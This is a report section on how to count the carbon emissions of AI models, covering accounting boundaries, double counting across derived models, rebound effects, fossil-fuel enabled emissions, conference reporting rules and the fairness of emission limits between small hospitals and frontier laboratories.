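OpenAI trained GPT-4o before Penda's clinics used it, and people around the world use the same model. The training emissions could count toward OpenAI's total alone, or partly toward the totals of Penda and the researchers who tested AI Consult. Which emissions a researcher includes can change a project's calculated footprint more than a hundredfold.

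### Six possible boundaries

The narrowest account covers only the final training run. Patterson and colleagues gave such figures for five language models, and Meta gives them for its Llama models. The developer can measure the electricity directly, and the figure doesn't depend on anyone else's behaviour. Patterson and colleagues kept design searches separate because many later models can reuse the design a search finds.

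Strubell and colleagues counted failed and exploratory runs as well, since a team cannot produce the final model without them. Morrison and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3, whose final runs took only 18% of the total GPU-hours. Morand and colleagues also consider hardware manufacturing, since buying more efficient chips moves some of the environmental damage to factories and mines.

A broader count includes emissions from everyone's later use of the model. Kocak and colleagues include this use because they expect it to take far more energy than training. Raza and colleagues would also count emissions from every model that others derive from a released one.

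The widest boundary includes effects outside computing, such as a journey that a patient no longer makes or an oil well that a company would not otherwise have drilled. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that focusing narrowly on direct emissions misrepresents AI's effect on the climate.

Luccioni and colleagues build on a framework that Kaack and colleagues published in 2022. It sorts the effects of machine learning on emissions into three groups:

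- Computing effects come from the electricity and the hardware.
- Application effects come from what people do with a model, such as forecasting wind power or finding oil.
- System-level effects come from wider changes in prices, habits and infrastructure.

If a hospital runs software that shortens MRI scans, the electricity the GPU uses is a computing effect and the electricity the scanner saves is an application effect. If the hospital then uses the freed time to scan more patients, the emissions from those scans are a system-level effect. Kaack and colleagues expected estimates to become less precise from computing to application to system-level effects, while the effects could become larger.

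### One model, retrained by 100 hospitals

Suppose a hospital trains the brain-tumour model described earlier and releases it for free. A hundred other hospitals retrain it on their own scans, and all 101 then use it on 1,000 scans a year for five years. The table uses figures from earlier sections where they exist, and an assumed 470 grams of CO2e per kWh, roughly the world average.

| Boundary | Added | Running total | Assumption |
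|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 31 kg | 31 kg | 66.1 kWh |
| Trials and failed runs | 124 kg | 155 kg | the final run is a fifth of all computing |
| Making the hardware | 85 kg | 240 kg | 46 grams per GPU-hour, as for Kuma at half use |
| Use in 101 hospitals | 339 kg | 579 kg | 1.43 watt-hours per scan |
| 100 retrained versions | 4,800 kg | 5,379 kg | each takes as long as the original final run |
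| Effects on scanning | 74 tonnes more or less | −68 to +79 tonnes | one MRI examination more or fewer per 100 scans |

The final run accounts for 0.6% of the computing total and the retrained versions for 89%. The retrained versions' share depends on how long the other hospitals train. If each stopped after six hours, as Barakat and colleagues did in their short run, the 100 versions together would add about 80 kilograms.

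The table also assumes that the hospitals' computers would be on anyway. If every hospital kept a workstation running for this model alone, idle electricity would add about 197 tonnes, more than 30 times the emissions from all the other computing.

The last row uses Truhn and colleagues' figure of 14.6 kilograms per MRI examination. At that rate, avoiding one examination for about every 1,400 scans would offset the 5,379 kilograms. The real saving would be smaller, because a scanner's cooling system draws power even when no patient is inside.

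Whether releasing the model raised emissions depends on what the other hospitals would have done otherwise. If each had developed its own model from scratch, they would have emitted about 24 tonnes in development instead of 4.8. If they would have used no model, the release caused the 4.8 tonnes and most of the emissions from use.

#### Double counting

Adding up the hospitals' reports can count the same emissions twice. Suppose the first hospital claims responsibility for the whole family of models and reports 5,379 kilograms, while the other 100 report a total of 5,136 kilograms for their own retraining and use. The sum is 10,515 kilograms, almost twice what the computing emitted.

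The error is larger if every hospital includes the development of the original model because its own version depends on it. The same 240 kilograms then appear 101 times, and the reports add up to about 29 tonnes.

Each hospital could avoid this by reporting only its own computing. Alternatively, all 101 could split the original 240 kilograms equally, at about 2.4 kilograms each, but when the first hospital releases its model, it cannot know how many others will use it.

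Overlap causes errors when a health ministry or a journal adds the figures together, but not when the first hospital only wants to know how releasing the model affected emissions. Savings can overlap too, since the developer, the hospital and the scanner's manufacturer may all claim the same avoided scan.

### Tracking derived models

In a January 2026 position paper, Raza and colleagues argue for counting derived models. They note that the website Hugging Face hosts over two million models, datasets and applications. Adapting one model takes little energy, but they argue that thousands of adaptations can together use more than the original training. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource and nobody sees the total damage.

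Raza and colleagues propose a remedy called Data and Impact Accounting. Each model's public description would list the hardware, the training time, the carbon intensity of the electricity, the water use and the model it came from. A public dashboard would then add up the figures for each family of models. Developers who adapt a model would report only the extra computing, which would prevent most double counting.

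Their main example does not support their claim about size. They say that 146 documented derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 each needed 1 to 500 GPU-hours, and that together these took 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But even if all 146 took 500 GPU-hours, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original.

It would take 7,700 derivatives, at 500 hours each, to use half as much computing as the original model. That many may exist, because people do not document every version, but the count of 146 is not evidence that they do. Raza and colleagues also suggest that their scheme could prevent up to half of redundant computing. For the documented derivatives, that would save less than 0.5% of the computing Meta used.

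The argument is stronger for small models. The original brain-tumour model took so little computing that 100 retrained versions easily exceed it, whereas Llama 3 took so much that 146 versions add little to the total. But the hospitals' 4.8 tonnes are only about 0.2% of the 2,290 tonnes that Meta reported for Llama 3.

Raza and colleagues also consider the objection that developers might report false or incomplete figures. They reply that rough figures are enough to show trends and orders of magnitude. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but if only careful developers report, a family's total could look small because most of its members were never counted.

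### The rebound effect

When a machine or program becomes more efficient, people often use it more, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Prajwal and colleagues' kidney model uses 14.3 kWh to analyse 10,000 scans. A version that needed half the energy per scan would use 7.2 kWh for the same number of scans, but the total would rise if people used it to analyse more.

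| Scans | Electricity | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.2 kWh | none |
| 15,000 | 10.7 kWh | 50% |
| 20,000 | 14.3 kWh | 100% |
| 30,000 | 21.5 kWh | 200% |

The last row is an example of Jevons' paradox, in which greater efficiency raises consumption. William Stanley Jevons described it in the 19th century, after more efficient steam engines had made coal worth burning for more purposes.

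He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, give a formula for the point at which the saving disappears:

break-even rise in use = saving ÷ (1 − saving)

A 20% cut in energy per use is cancelled out if use rises by 25%, and a 50% cut if use doubles. Rottenberg and colleagues quote Google's statement that the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year. Users would have to send 33 times as many of these prompts to cancel out that cut, though a smaller rise could be enough if they also asked for longer answers, images or video.

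According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires an efficiency gain and demand that responds to it. A hospital would be unlikely to analyse more scans because each analysis used 0.7 watt-hours less, which saves about a seventieth of a US cent. But it might well do more CT scans if software saved its radiologists time, and each extra scan would use far more electricity than its analysis.

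#### Kinds of rebound and the evidence for them

Luccioni and colleagues describe several kinds of rebound. In a direct rebound, people use more of a product because it became cheaper. In an indirect rebound, they spend the savings on something else, as when the owner of an efficient car puts the money saved on fuel towards a flight. Saving time can have a similar effect, for example if someone with a robot vacuum cleaner spends the free hour driving to the shops. Economy-wide rebounds occur when a technology changes whole industries.

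As evidence of a direct rebound, Raza and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although its chips had become more efficient. The increase is consistent with a rebound, but Nvidia might have sold more chips anyway because chatbots had become popular. They concede that nobody has yet firmly established cause and effect.

Luccioni and colleagues are cautious about Jevons' paradox, which they say explains less when a technology spreads through many industries at once. They point out that dot-com-era forecasts of soaring electricity use proved wrong, partly because data centres became much more efficient. They do not think AI will necessarily follow the same path, and they consider it too simple to ask whether AI is good or bad for the climate overall.

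He and colleagues estimated the rebound across the United States if businesses adopted AI fully. Energy use outside data centres would rise by about 630 TWh a year, compared with the 176 TWh that US data centres used in 2023. Industry and transport together would use about 690 TWh more, because lower costs lead companies to make and move more goods. Commercial buildings, which in this study include health care, would save about 64 TWh, because cheaper heating or scheduling does not make people want many more offices or wards.

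These figures depend on assumptions about how strongly customers respond to lower prices. No estimates of rebound from AI exist for these industries, so He and colleagues borrowed figures from other technologies. Some of the transport figures come from ride-hailing, which may be a poor guide to freight. They put the national increase at about 150 to 1,200 TWh. They describe the saving in commercial buildings as borderline.

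Economic growth from AI could cause more warming than the computing itself. MIT Sloan reports that in the climate model En-ROADS, direct emissions from AI and data centres add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and that if AI also raised the world's economic output by 25%, warming would increase from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

### Oil and gas

AI can also raise emissions by making fossil fuels cheaper to produce. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, a review from February 2026, found no studies that explicitly assessed whether AI reinforces high-emission industries. In August, Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev published such a study in *npj Climate Action*.

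The Alpines, who are former Microsoft employees, campaign about what they call enabled emissions, meaning pollution that a technology makes possible but doesn't release directly. Atkin (2026), in *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought*, gives the example of a 2019 partnership that Microsoft and ExxonMobil said could raise oil production by up to 50,000 barrels a day. At roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel, burning that much oil would emit about 8 million tonnes a year, some 50 times Epoch AI's estimate of the emissions from training Grok 4.

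Not all of those 8 million tonnes would be additional, because extra oil lowers the price and leads other producers to pump less. The Alpines and their co-authors therefore used a model of the world economy. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, they used data and forecasts about AI to estimate productivity gains for both fossil fuels and renewable energy, and matched the model to the International Energy Agency's projections for 2035. They then ran 64 scenarios with different gains.

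According to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*, AI's net effect across fossil fuels and renewables was to add 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024, and 3.3 to 13.3 times the International Energy Agency's estimate of emissions from data centres. Inside Climate News adds that AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as oil and gas to keep emissions level.

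Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI gave fossil fuels no productivity gain. But the model behind these scenarios leaves out possible breakthroughs, such as fusion power or long-term energy storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the team behind the model, told Axios that he did not know how anyone could predict and model those.

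Another study in the same journal reached a much more hopeful figure. The Grantham Research Institute's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* puts the possible emissions savings in power, transport and food at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, more than data centres would add. This estimate assumes that people apply AI effectively in those areas, whereas the Alpines' study covers what happens when oil companies use it too.

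Subtracting one result from the other would not give AI's overall effect. Both studies include AI's benefits for electricity generation, so the subtraction would count some of them twice.

A hospital cannot work out from either total what to put in its own account. A brain-tumour model does not help anybody find oil, so its developers have no share in the enabled emissions. The share is harder to determine for the developer of a general language model, because an oil company and a clinic may both be customers.

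### Emissions that a medical model avoids

A medical model might prevent an unnecessary scan, spare a patient a journey or catch a disease before it needs intensive treatment. To claim any of these as an emissions saving, a project needs to compare the model with usual care. Thomson and colleagues found no radiology study that made this comparison.

The result can depend entirely on what usual care is. Suppose a clinic checks 1,000 people for diabetic eye disease with Bellemo and colleagues' model, and sends those it flags to a hospital 20 kilometres away. If 22.5% need a referral and the model is as accurate for whole patients as it was for single eyes, it flags about 292 people. A return trip by car emits about 4.8 kilograms, so the trips emit 1.4 tonnes in total.

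If all 1,000 people would otherwise have travelled to the hospital for a check, the model avoids 708 trips and saves 3.4 tonnes. If nobody would otherwise have checked them, it adds 1.4 tonnes. Those added emissions are not a good reason to reject the model, because they come from people travelling to care that may save their sight.

A proper comparison would assign some clinics to use the model and others to continue as before, then count scans, journeys and treatments in both groups. It would have to run long enough to include late effects, because early detection can add scans and treatment in the first year but prevent an operation in the fifth.

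Kocak and colleagues believe that AI could reduce the number of scans that have little value. They give examples of savings, including a 25% smaller carbon footprint at an imaging centre, but label them hypothetical. On costs, they insist that the long-term benefits "have to be proven rather than assumed", and the same standard makes sense for emissions.

### Measurable or complete

The case for wide boundaries is that they include the effects most likely to matter. In the hospital example, counting only the final run would miss over 99% of the emissions from computing, and could encourage the team to spend weeks saving a few kilograms. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, want developers to assess a model's effects on the wider economy and environment before releasing it, and to weigh them against its social benefits.

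But developers often cannot know these effects in advance. The first hospital could not have predicted that 100 others would retrain its model, let alone whether their doctors would order more scans. Schön and colleagues accept that such effects are hard to quantify.

A wide boundary can also make an estimate worse if the added emissions are poorly guessed. Kocak and colleagues took the training emissions of 20 large AI systems, about 103,000 tonnes, and multiplied them by 1,000 to include the systems' use. The result, 103 million tonnes, is about three-quarters of the total that the Alpines' comparison implies for all the world's data centres, which also store files, stream films and run every other AI system.

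The earlier spending figures suggest a much smaller multiple. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its 2024 computing budget on research and development, so serving customers cannot have cost hundreds of times as much as research. If final runs took 10% to 23% of the research budget, the company spent only about 6 to 13 times as much on all its computing as on those runs. A popular model may have a higher ratio over its lifetime, but Kocak and colleagues' total would have been more useful if calculated with a range of multiples.

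Readers may also mistake a precise but narrow figure for a complete one. A team can measure the electricity used in its final training run to within a few per cent and still leave out most of its project's emissions.

A research project should count the emissions from all its runs and a share of the emissions from making its hardware, since the team chose both and can measure or estimate them. It should report emissions from later use and from derived models separately and state the assumptions behind them, so that others can replace the estimates when they have data. Any change in emissions from patients' scans and journeys needs a separate study.

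Even a rough estimate of those effects can show a team what to measure next. In the hospital example, the effect on scanning would still be larger than that of all the computing if the estimate were ten times too high, but nobody would know whether it raised or lowered emissions. The hospitals would learn more by counting the MRI examinations their doctors order than by measuring the GPU's energy use more precisely.

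## What researchers should be asked to do

Conferences, journals and funders could reward efficient models, limit emissions, or ask researchers to publish how much energy their experiments use. Some writers think research emits too little to justify any of these measures. The measures would also affect laboratories very differently, depending on their budgets and how their country generates electricity.

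### Publishing the figures

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to report how long a model takes to train and how much its results depend on the chosen settings. In 2020, Henderson and colleagues asked for energy and carbon figures as well. Of the 100 papers they examined from the 2019 NeurIPS, the largest yearly machine learning conference, one measured energy use and none gave carbon emissions.

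NeurIPS now rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. The 2026 version has questions about the hardware used, how long each experiment ran, the total computing used and whether failed or preliminary experiments needed more, but none about electricity or carbon. Authors can answer "No" and give a reason, generally without risking rejection. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) also asks researchers to consider whether their work will produce "substantial amounts of greenhouse gasses", but it sets no threshold.

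The medical imaging conference MICCAI is a little more specific but less strict. Its *Paper Submission Guidelines* for 2025 encourage authors to give the average running time "or estimated energy cost" of each result, so an author can comply by reporting only the running time. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2026 do not mention energy or carbon. They invite reviewers to credit "frugal technology", but only in papers on computer-assisted surgery and similar interventions.

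Few researchers volunteer information about their energy use and carbon emissions. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) checked all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported in some form how much computing they used, and about 1% mentioned sustainability or environmental effects.

The 40% figure is probably too low for papers that had something to report, because some NeurIPS papers are purely theoretical. McGinness and colleagues also used a language model to read the papers. They chose a small model that agreed with four stronger ones at least 90% of the time on a sample of 200, but all five could have made the same mistakes. Correcting for these problems would probably still leave the 1% figure small.

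At least one other conference does better on environmental effects. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) found that 57 of 396 papers (14%) at a conference on AI in education considered environmental impact. Papers on language processing often omit computing figures too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 240 papers from that field that named their GPUs. Only 92 gave any sign of how much computing they had used, so most did not report how long the GPUs ran.

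McGinness and colleagues want NeurIPS to require every paper to report its carbon emissions. They compare this to writing down what one eats, which can lead people to eat better, but they offer no evidence that reporting emissions has a similar effect. A better argument for disclosure is that other teams can see how much computing a method needs before they copy it. A hospital with one GPU needs to know whether a published result took five days on one GPU or on a hundred.

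#### Which number to publish

A carbon figure alone can mislead. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that its main experiments used 71 kWh over 114 hours. They emitted 2.56 kilograms of CO2e in Sweden, where electricity causes only 36 grams per kWh. On South Africa's grid, at about 870 grams per kWh, the same experiments would have emitted 62 kilograms. A reader who saw only the two carbon figures might think a South African team had been wasteful.

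Researchers can avoid this by publishing the kilowatt-hours, the GPU-hours and the type of GPU, so that anyone can calculate emissions for another grid. They should also publish the number of trial runs, since these can multiply the total several times over.

Researchers who use a company's model over the internet cannot measure its electricity. The data-frugality team left out its use of ChatGPT for this reason. McGinness and colleagues suggest a rough estimate:

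operations = 2 × active weights × tokens read and written

If a company keeps its model's number of weights secret, the researcher can assume 50 billion, about as many as a comparable open model activates. Labelling 3,000 radiology reports of 1,000 tokens each would then take 300 million billion operations, which the researcher can convert to electricity using published figures for the chip. If the real model activates 200 billion weights, the estimate is four times too low. The estimate is still accurate enough to show whether emissions are in grams or kilograms, but too rough to compare two companies.

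### Rewarding efficiency

Disclosure leaves readers to decide how much is too much. In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz and colleagues proposed that reviewers judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy. They used the term "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using ever more computing. They acknowledged that it had produced valuable results but thought it was too dominant. A 2025 systematic review, also titled *Green AI*, found that researchers still mostly use the 2019 paper's definition.

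Schwartz and colleagues described the cost of a result as a product of three things:

cost ∝ cost of processing one example × number of examples × number of trial runs

Doubling all three means the result takes eight times as much computation. Accuracy rises much more slowly, so the last percentage point can take more computation than all the earlier ones combined. They preferred to compare papers by counting floating-point operations, because the count is the same whether the GPU is old or new and whether it runs on coal power or hydropower. But the count only loosely predicts electricity use, as the lighter kidney-tumour networks showed.

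#### Scores that combine accuracy and cost

Selvan and another group of colleagues later proposed a score for medical image models called performance per resource unit:

score = performance ÷ (1 + relative resource use)

Performance runs from 0 to 1. Relative resource use is 0 for the model in the comparison that uses the least and 1 for the one that uses the most, and it can measure energy, carbon, memory or time. The score has the same flaw as the one Lan and colleagues used for pathology, because it ignores how much the models' resource use differs. A perfect model that uses the most resources scores 0.5. If performance means the AUROC, the model that uses the least can also score 0.5 by guessing.

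McGinness and colleagues measure how quickly accuracy improves during training. They fit this curve to the results:

accuracy = highest accuracy × (1 − e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here t is the carbon emitted so far, t₀ allows for a slow start, and k is the score. With a k of 0.1 per gram, the gap between the model's current and highest accuracy halves with every 7 grams emitted. In their tests on three small tasks, models with a higher k needed less carbon to train. But a model that quickly reaches 70% and stays there can have a higher k than one that climbs slowly to 95%, so k is useful only when reported with accuracy. Because t is in grams of carbon, moving the computer to Sweden also raises k without changing the model.

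Their other proposal is to choose the cheapest model whose accuracy is close enough to the best. "Close enough" means that the difference is no larger than the combined uncertainty of the two results:

difference ≤ √(uncertainty of best² + uncertainty of other²)

This rule avoids arbitrary weights, but it could be dangerous in medicine because a developer could justify a worse model by testing it on fewer people. Suppose the best model is right for 90% of patients and a smaller one for 86%. In a test on 100 patients, the uncertainties are about 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points, or 4.6 combined. That is more than the 4-point gap between the models, so the rule selects the smaller one. In a test on 10,000 patients, the combined uncertainty is under half a point, and the rule selects the larger one. A hospital should decide beforehand how much accuracy it would give up, and test enough patients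 to detect a loss of that size.

A contest can compare the efficiency of models more fairly than a formula can. *Energy efficient Medical Image Processing*, a challenge linked to MICCAI, planned to run every entry on the same server with four A100 GPUs and measure the electricity used for a full training run and to process new images. An entrant's own hardware and electricity grid would then not affect the result, though entrants would still need a computer to develop their models.

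#### Five guidelines for medical imaging

Selvan and colleagues also give five practical rules, the THETA guidelines. Each is easier for some laboratories to follow than for others.

| Guideline | Likely saving | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Track and report energy use | none directly | free software or a cheap meter |
| Use better methods than grid search to choose settings | often most of the trial runs | some expertise |
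| Use efficient hardware and settings | up to 23% from adjusting the chip's speed | control of the machine, or money for a new one |
| Choose where and when to train | threefold or more in carbon | permission to move data, or time to wait |
| Always use mixed precision | 14% to 26% of electricity | a fairly recent GPU |

The second guideline probably saves the most electricity. A grid search tries every combination of settings, so five settings with four possible values each require 1,024 runs. A random search tries combinations picked by chance, and 60 of them have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5%. Switching to random search shortens the project by as much as it cuts electricity use, at no extra cost.

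Choosing where to run computations mainly helps researchers who already rent computers. A Kenyan hospital that isn't allowed to send scans abroad cannot choose its electricity grid, and buying a more efficient GPU would use up money it may need for labelling scans.

### Setting a limit

Selvan and colleagues suggest that efficient methods may simply lead researchers to run more experiments. They propose rationing, for example by stopping the search for a better model once it has used a fixed carbon budget. They do not say how large the budget should be or who would enforce it.

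If only individual projects were limited, a laboratory could still increase its total by starting more of them. A limit on the laboratory's yearly total would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how much each laboratory deserved.

The unit of a limit matters as much as its size. The table shows how many complete runs of the brain-tumour job a budget of 30 kilograms of CO2e would allow. The figures for Sweden and Denmark use the 2024 averages in the data-frugality paper. Kenya's figure is an assumption for a grid that runs mostly on renewable energy.

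| Grid | Grams per kWh | Electricity allowed | Brain-tumour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 36 | 833 kWh | 12.6 |
| Kenya | 100 (assumed) | 300 kWh | 4.5 |
| Denmark | 143 | 210 kWh | 3.2 |
| World average | 470 | 64 kWh | just under 1 |
| South Africa | 870 | 34 kWh | 0.5 |

Under the rule, a Swedish team could train the model a dozen times, but a South African team could not finish training it once. The rule favours researchers who work near dams, wind farms or geothermal plants, though they did nothing to build them. The richer country does not always benefit, since a Kenyan team would do better than a Danish one.

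Limiting kilowatt-hours would treat all grids alike but would penalise old hardware. In Patterson and colleagues' correction of the "five cars" estimate, the choice of chip alone changed the result by a factor of 3.3. Limiting operations would treat all grids and chips alike, but it would give nobody a reason to use clean electricity.

#### A price instead of a quota

Governments could instead tax carbon throughout the economy, with no special rule for research. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 if it affects growth as much as earlier information technology did, and 0.8°C if it resembles an industrial revolution. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the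 second. With the best carbon tax in the model, they cancel only 3.6% and 1.1%, respectively.

These numbers depend on guesses about growth over 75 years, and the model does not represent the energy sector separately. The comparison between policies is still informative, because a tax also covers the factories, lorries and machines that run because of AI, which rules for researchers could not cover. In the model, a carbon tax makes AI a better investment, because reducing climate damage raises later returns.

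A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would have cost xAI about $15 million for Grok 4's final training run. That is 3% of the run's estimated cost and would not have stopped the project. But the same run would have emitted about 62,000 tonnes on California's grid instead of 154,000, according to the writer Andy Masley, so cleaner electricity would have saved xAI about $9 million in tax.

### Are research emissions too small to matter?

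Masley, in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, objects to comparing a model's training with one person's flights or car, because hundreds of millions of people use a popular chatbot and its training therefore resembles the manufacture of a mass product. Masley estimates that training a typical leading model emits about 80,000 tonnes. Divided among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that is 89 grams each, about half the emissions from making a compact disc. Making one year's iPhones emits about 12 million tonnes.

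Masley doubles an older estimate to account for experiments and hardware. Final training runs now make up less than a quarter of research computing at several companies, so multiplying by at least four seems more realistic. That gives roughly 360 grams per user, which is under 1% of the emissions from making one iPhone. With this correction, the argument still holds for products with that many users.

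This defence does not cover most research, because few people ever use the models described in papers. Medical research needs a different defence, that its total emissions are tiny. Selvan and colleagues' low estimate for training the models in all the papers on outlining structures in medical images submitted to MICCAI in one year was 6.3 tonnes. Masley's figures for full planes imply that a return flight between San Francisco and Sydney emits about 2.6 tonnes per passenger, so two or three passengers making that trip would account for as much as all of that training.

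MICCAI nevertheless requires an author of every accepted paper to attend in person. It offers some grants but does not accept lack of travel money as an excuse. If one author from each of 531 papers flew that far, the trips would emit about 1,400 tonnes, over 200 times the estimate for training. Even if the training estimate is many times too low, letting people present from home would probably cut more carbon than any rule about GPUs. It would also help researchers who cannot afford the flight.

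#### The estimate for the United States

Two environmental economists, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Anthony Harding, examined which jobs AI could do in each part of the US economy and how that would affect energy use. According to Giles (2025), in *AI Adoption in the U.S. Adds ~900,000 Tonnes of CO₂ Annually*, the added emissions equal 0.02% of the national total. Moreno-Cruz said in the University of Waterloo's *AI's energy usage is less than previously thought* (2025) that "the effects on climate are not that significant."

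That estimate looks far too low as a total for AI computing. Grok 4's final run alone emitted about a sixth as much. On the average US grid, generating about 2.4 TWh of electricity emits 900,000 tonnes. *TokWatt* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 TWh worldwide in 2026, with 31% of that, or 175 TWh, going to servers designed for AI. That is over 70 times the 2.4 TWh, and a large part of those servers are in the United States. The economists' method starts from jobs, so it may be informative about offices and factories, but it cannot have captured all the data centres.

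#### A small share that grows quickly

The 175 TWh is about 0.6% of the world's electricity. At the world's average carbon intensity, generating it would emit roughly 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.2% of the energy-related total, so AI's share of emissions is still small.

Data centres' electricity use is also growing fast. Gartner's figure for all data centres rises by 26% between 2025 and 2026, a rate that would double it in three years. The International Energy Agency had projected 945 TWh for 2030, more than twice the 415 TWh of 2024, and raised this to 1,000 TWh in its November 2026 outlook.

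Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, goes further and says that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation. That seems too high for now. International flights emit over 500 million tonnes a year. For AI to exceed that, making the chips and buildings would have to emit several times as much as running them, but the evidence on hardware indicates that manufacturing emits much less than electricity use. Joshi's evidence about new power plants is more worrying. In a selection of major US data centre projects, 70% of the planned power comes from fossil fuels. Joshi estimates that the gas generators Anthropic agreed to buy in November 2026 would emit about 6 million tonnes a year.

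Masley and Joshi can both be right about the trend, because they divide the same emissions differently. Eighty-nine grams per user across 900 million users is about 80,000 tonnes. Masley also concedes that all AI training combined may reach whole percentage points of US electricity use.

A few companies produce most of the total emissions. The generators in that one purchase would emit almost a million times as much each year as Selvan and colleagues estimated for MICCAI. The world's emissions would fall measurably if a handful of companies powered their new data centres with wind and solar energy instead of gas, but the change would be too small to detect if every medical imaging researcher stopped training models.

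### Fairness between laboratories

The case for efficiency included concern for poorer researchers from the start. Schwartz and colleagues wanted AI research to be "more environmentally friendly and inclusive", because expensive methods shut out people who could not pay for the computing. Strubell and colleagues proposed that governments fund shared computers for universities, and calculated that buying the GPUs for their grammar project would have cost about half as much as renting them on demand.

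Reviewers can unintentionally exclude poorer teams by asking for more experiments. Selvan and colleagues observe that many reviewers want a new method compared with strong existing ones, and nnU-Net is a common choice. Suppose a reviewer asks for three more comparisons on each of three sets of images, all as large as the set of brain scans. The nine jobs would take 368 hours each, or 138 days in total on one GPU, and renting it would cost about $7,300 at $2.20 an hour. A large company could run the jobs on many GPUs and finish by the next morning. MICCAI tells reviewers not to ask for substantial additions, which protects poorer teams more than any of its advice on energy.

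#### Three rules, two organisations

One hypothetical organisation is a group of hospitals in Nairobi that trains ten models a year, each like the brain-tumour model and each using four times as much computing for trials as for the final run. The group uses 3,305 kWh a year and, at the assumed 100 grams per kWh, emits about 330 kilograms. The other is a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models. Its one final run this year matches Grok 4's, using 310 GWh and emitting 154,000 tonnes.

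| Rule | Nairobi hospitals | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may emit more than 1 tonne a year | comply, with room to triple their work | would have to stop almost completely |
| Everybody halves their emissions | train five models instead of ten, saving 165 kg | saves 77,000 tonnes |
| A charge of up to $100 a tonne, by ability to pay | pay between nothing and $33 | pays $15.4 million |
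| Duties only above 1 GWh a year | exempt | must report and reduce |

A single limit cannot suit both organisations. A limit of one tonne would end the training of large models, including any that hospitals later use. A limit high enough for the frontier laboratory would have no effect on anyone else. The one-tonne limit would also treat similar hospitals differently. A group in Johannesburg doing the same work as the one in Nairobi would emit 2.9 tonnes and exceed the limit because South Africa relies on coal for electricity.

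Equal percentage cuts are worse for the hospitals and reward whoever emitted the most before the cuts began. The hospitals would lose half of their research, and it would take about 467,000 such groups to reduce emissions by as much as the one company.

Charging by ability to pay fits the two cases better, since the laboratory pays nearly everything. But it is hard to decide who counts as poor. A wealthy company could rent a data centre in a low-income country or work through a local partner, so the rate would have to depend on who ordered the computing rather than where it took place. The charge also has to rise with emissions as well as income, because a well-funded hospital in Europe should not pay a large sum for a model that emits 30 kilograms.

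For the Nairobi hospitals, the paperwork could cost far more than the charge. If each project needed two days of reporting by someone earning $10 an hour, ten projects would cost $1,600 in staff time, about 50 times the full charge of $33. This is a good reason to limit disclosure for small projects to a few numbers that software can record automatically.

Placing duties only on the largest users would avoid that burden and lose very little. A threshold of 1 GWh a year is about 300 times what the Nairobi hospitals use. Because it counts electricity rather than carbon, it would apply equally to hospitals in Nairobi and Johannesburg. It would cover the Allen Institute, which used about 12 GWh to develop Olmo 3, but the institute already publishes most of what such a rule would require.

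Conferences cannot enforce this duty on companies that release models without submitting papers. Joshi reports that Anthropic has never published any energy or emissions data. Governments would have to write the duty into law, or large customers would have to write it into their contracts. Both would also have to count computing across a company and its subsidiaries, because the company could otherwise divide one training run among them.

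Of these rules, those that apply to the largest users save the most carbon relative to the research lost. Small laboratories could still report their kilowatt-hours, GPU-hours and number of runs, since that takes minutes and helps other teams plan, but there is no good reason to ration their training.

### When saving lives justifies the emissions

Doctors may object to any limit, arguing that a model that saves lives is worth its carbon. For small models, this argument is very strong. At the rate Lan and colleagues cite, one extra death for every 4,400 tonnes, the Nairobi hospitals would have to continue training for about 13,000 years to cause one death. The estimate of deaths per tonne is very uncertain, but the conclusion would hold even if it were wrong by a factor of 100.

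However, this argument applies only to models that have actually saved lives. Most research models never reach a patient, and even the large trial of AI Consult in Kenya did not show that patients did better. A team that has only measured accuracy on stored scans can say that its model might save lives, which justifies testing the model but not ignoring its costs.

The argument also does not excuse emissions that do not benefit patients. In Lan and colleagues' tests on kidney transplants, cutting the slides into larger tiles reduced emissions by more than 90% and made the diagnosis more accurate, so concern for patients would not justify using the smaller tiles.

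The people who benefit from a model are also often not the people climate change harms. This hardly matters for a few kilograms of carbon, but it becomes a real objection when the same reasoning is used to justify a very large model.

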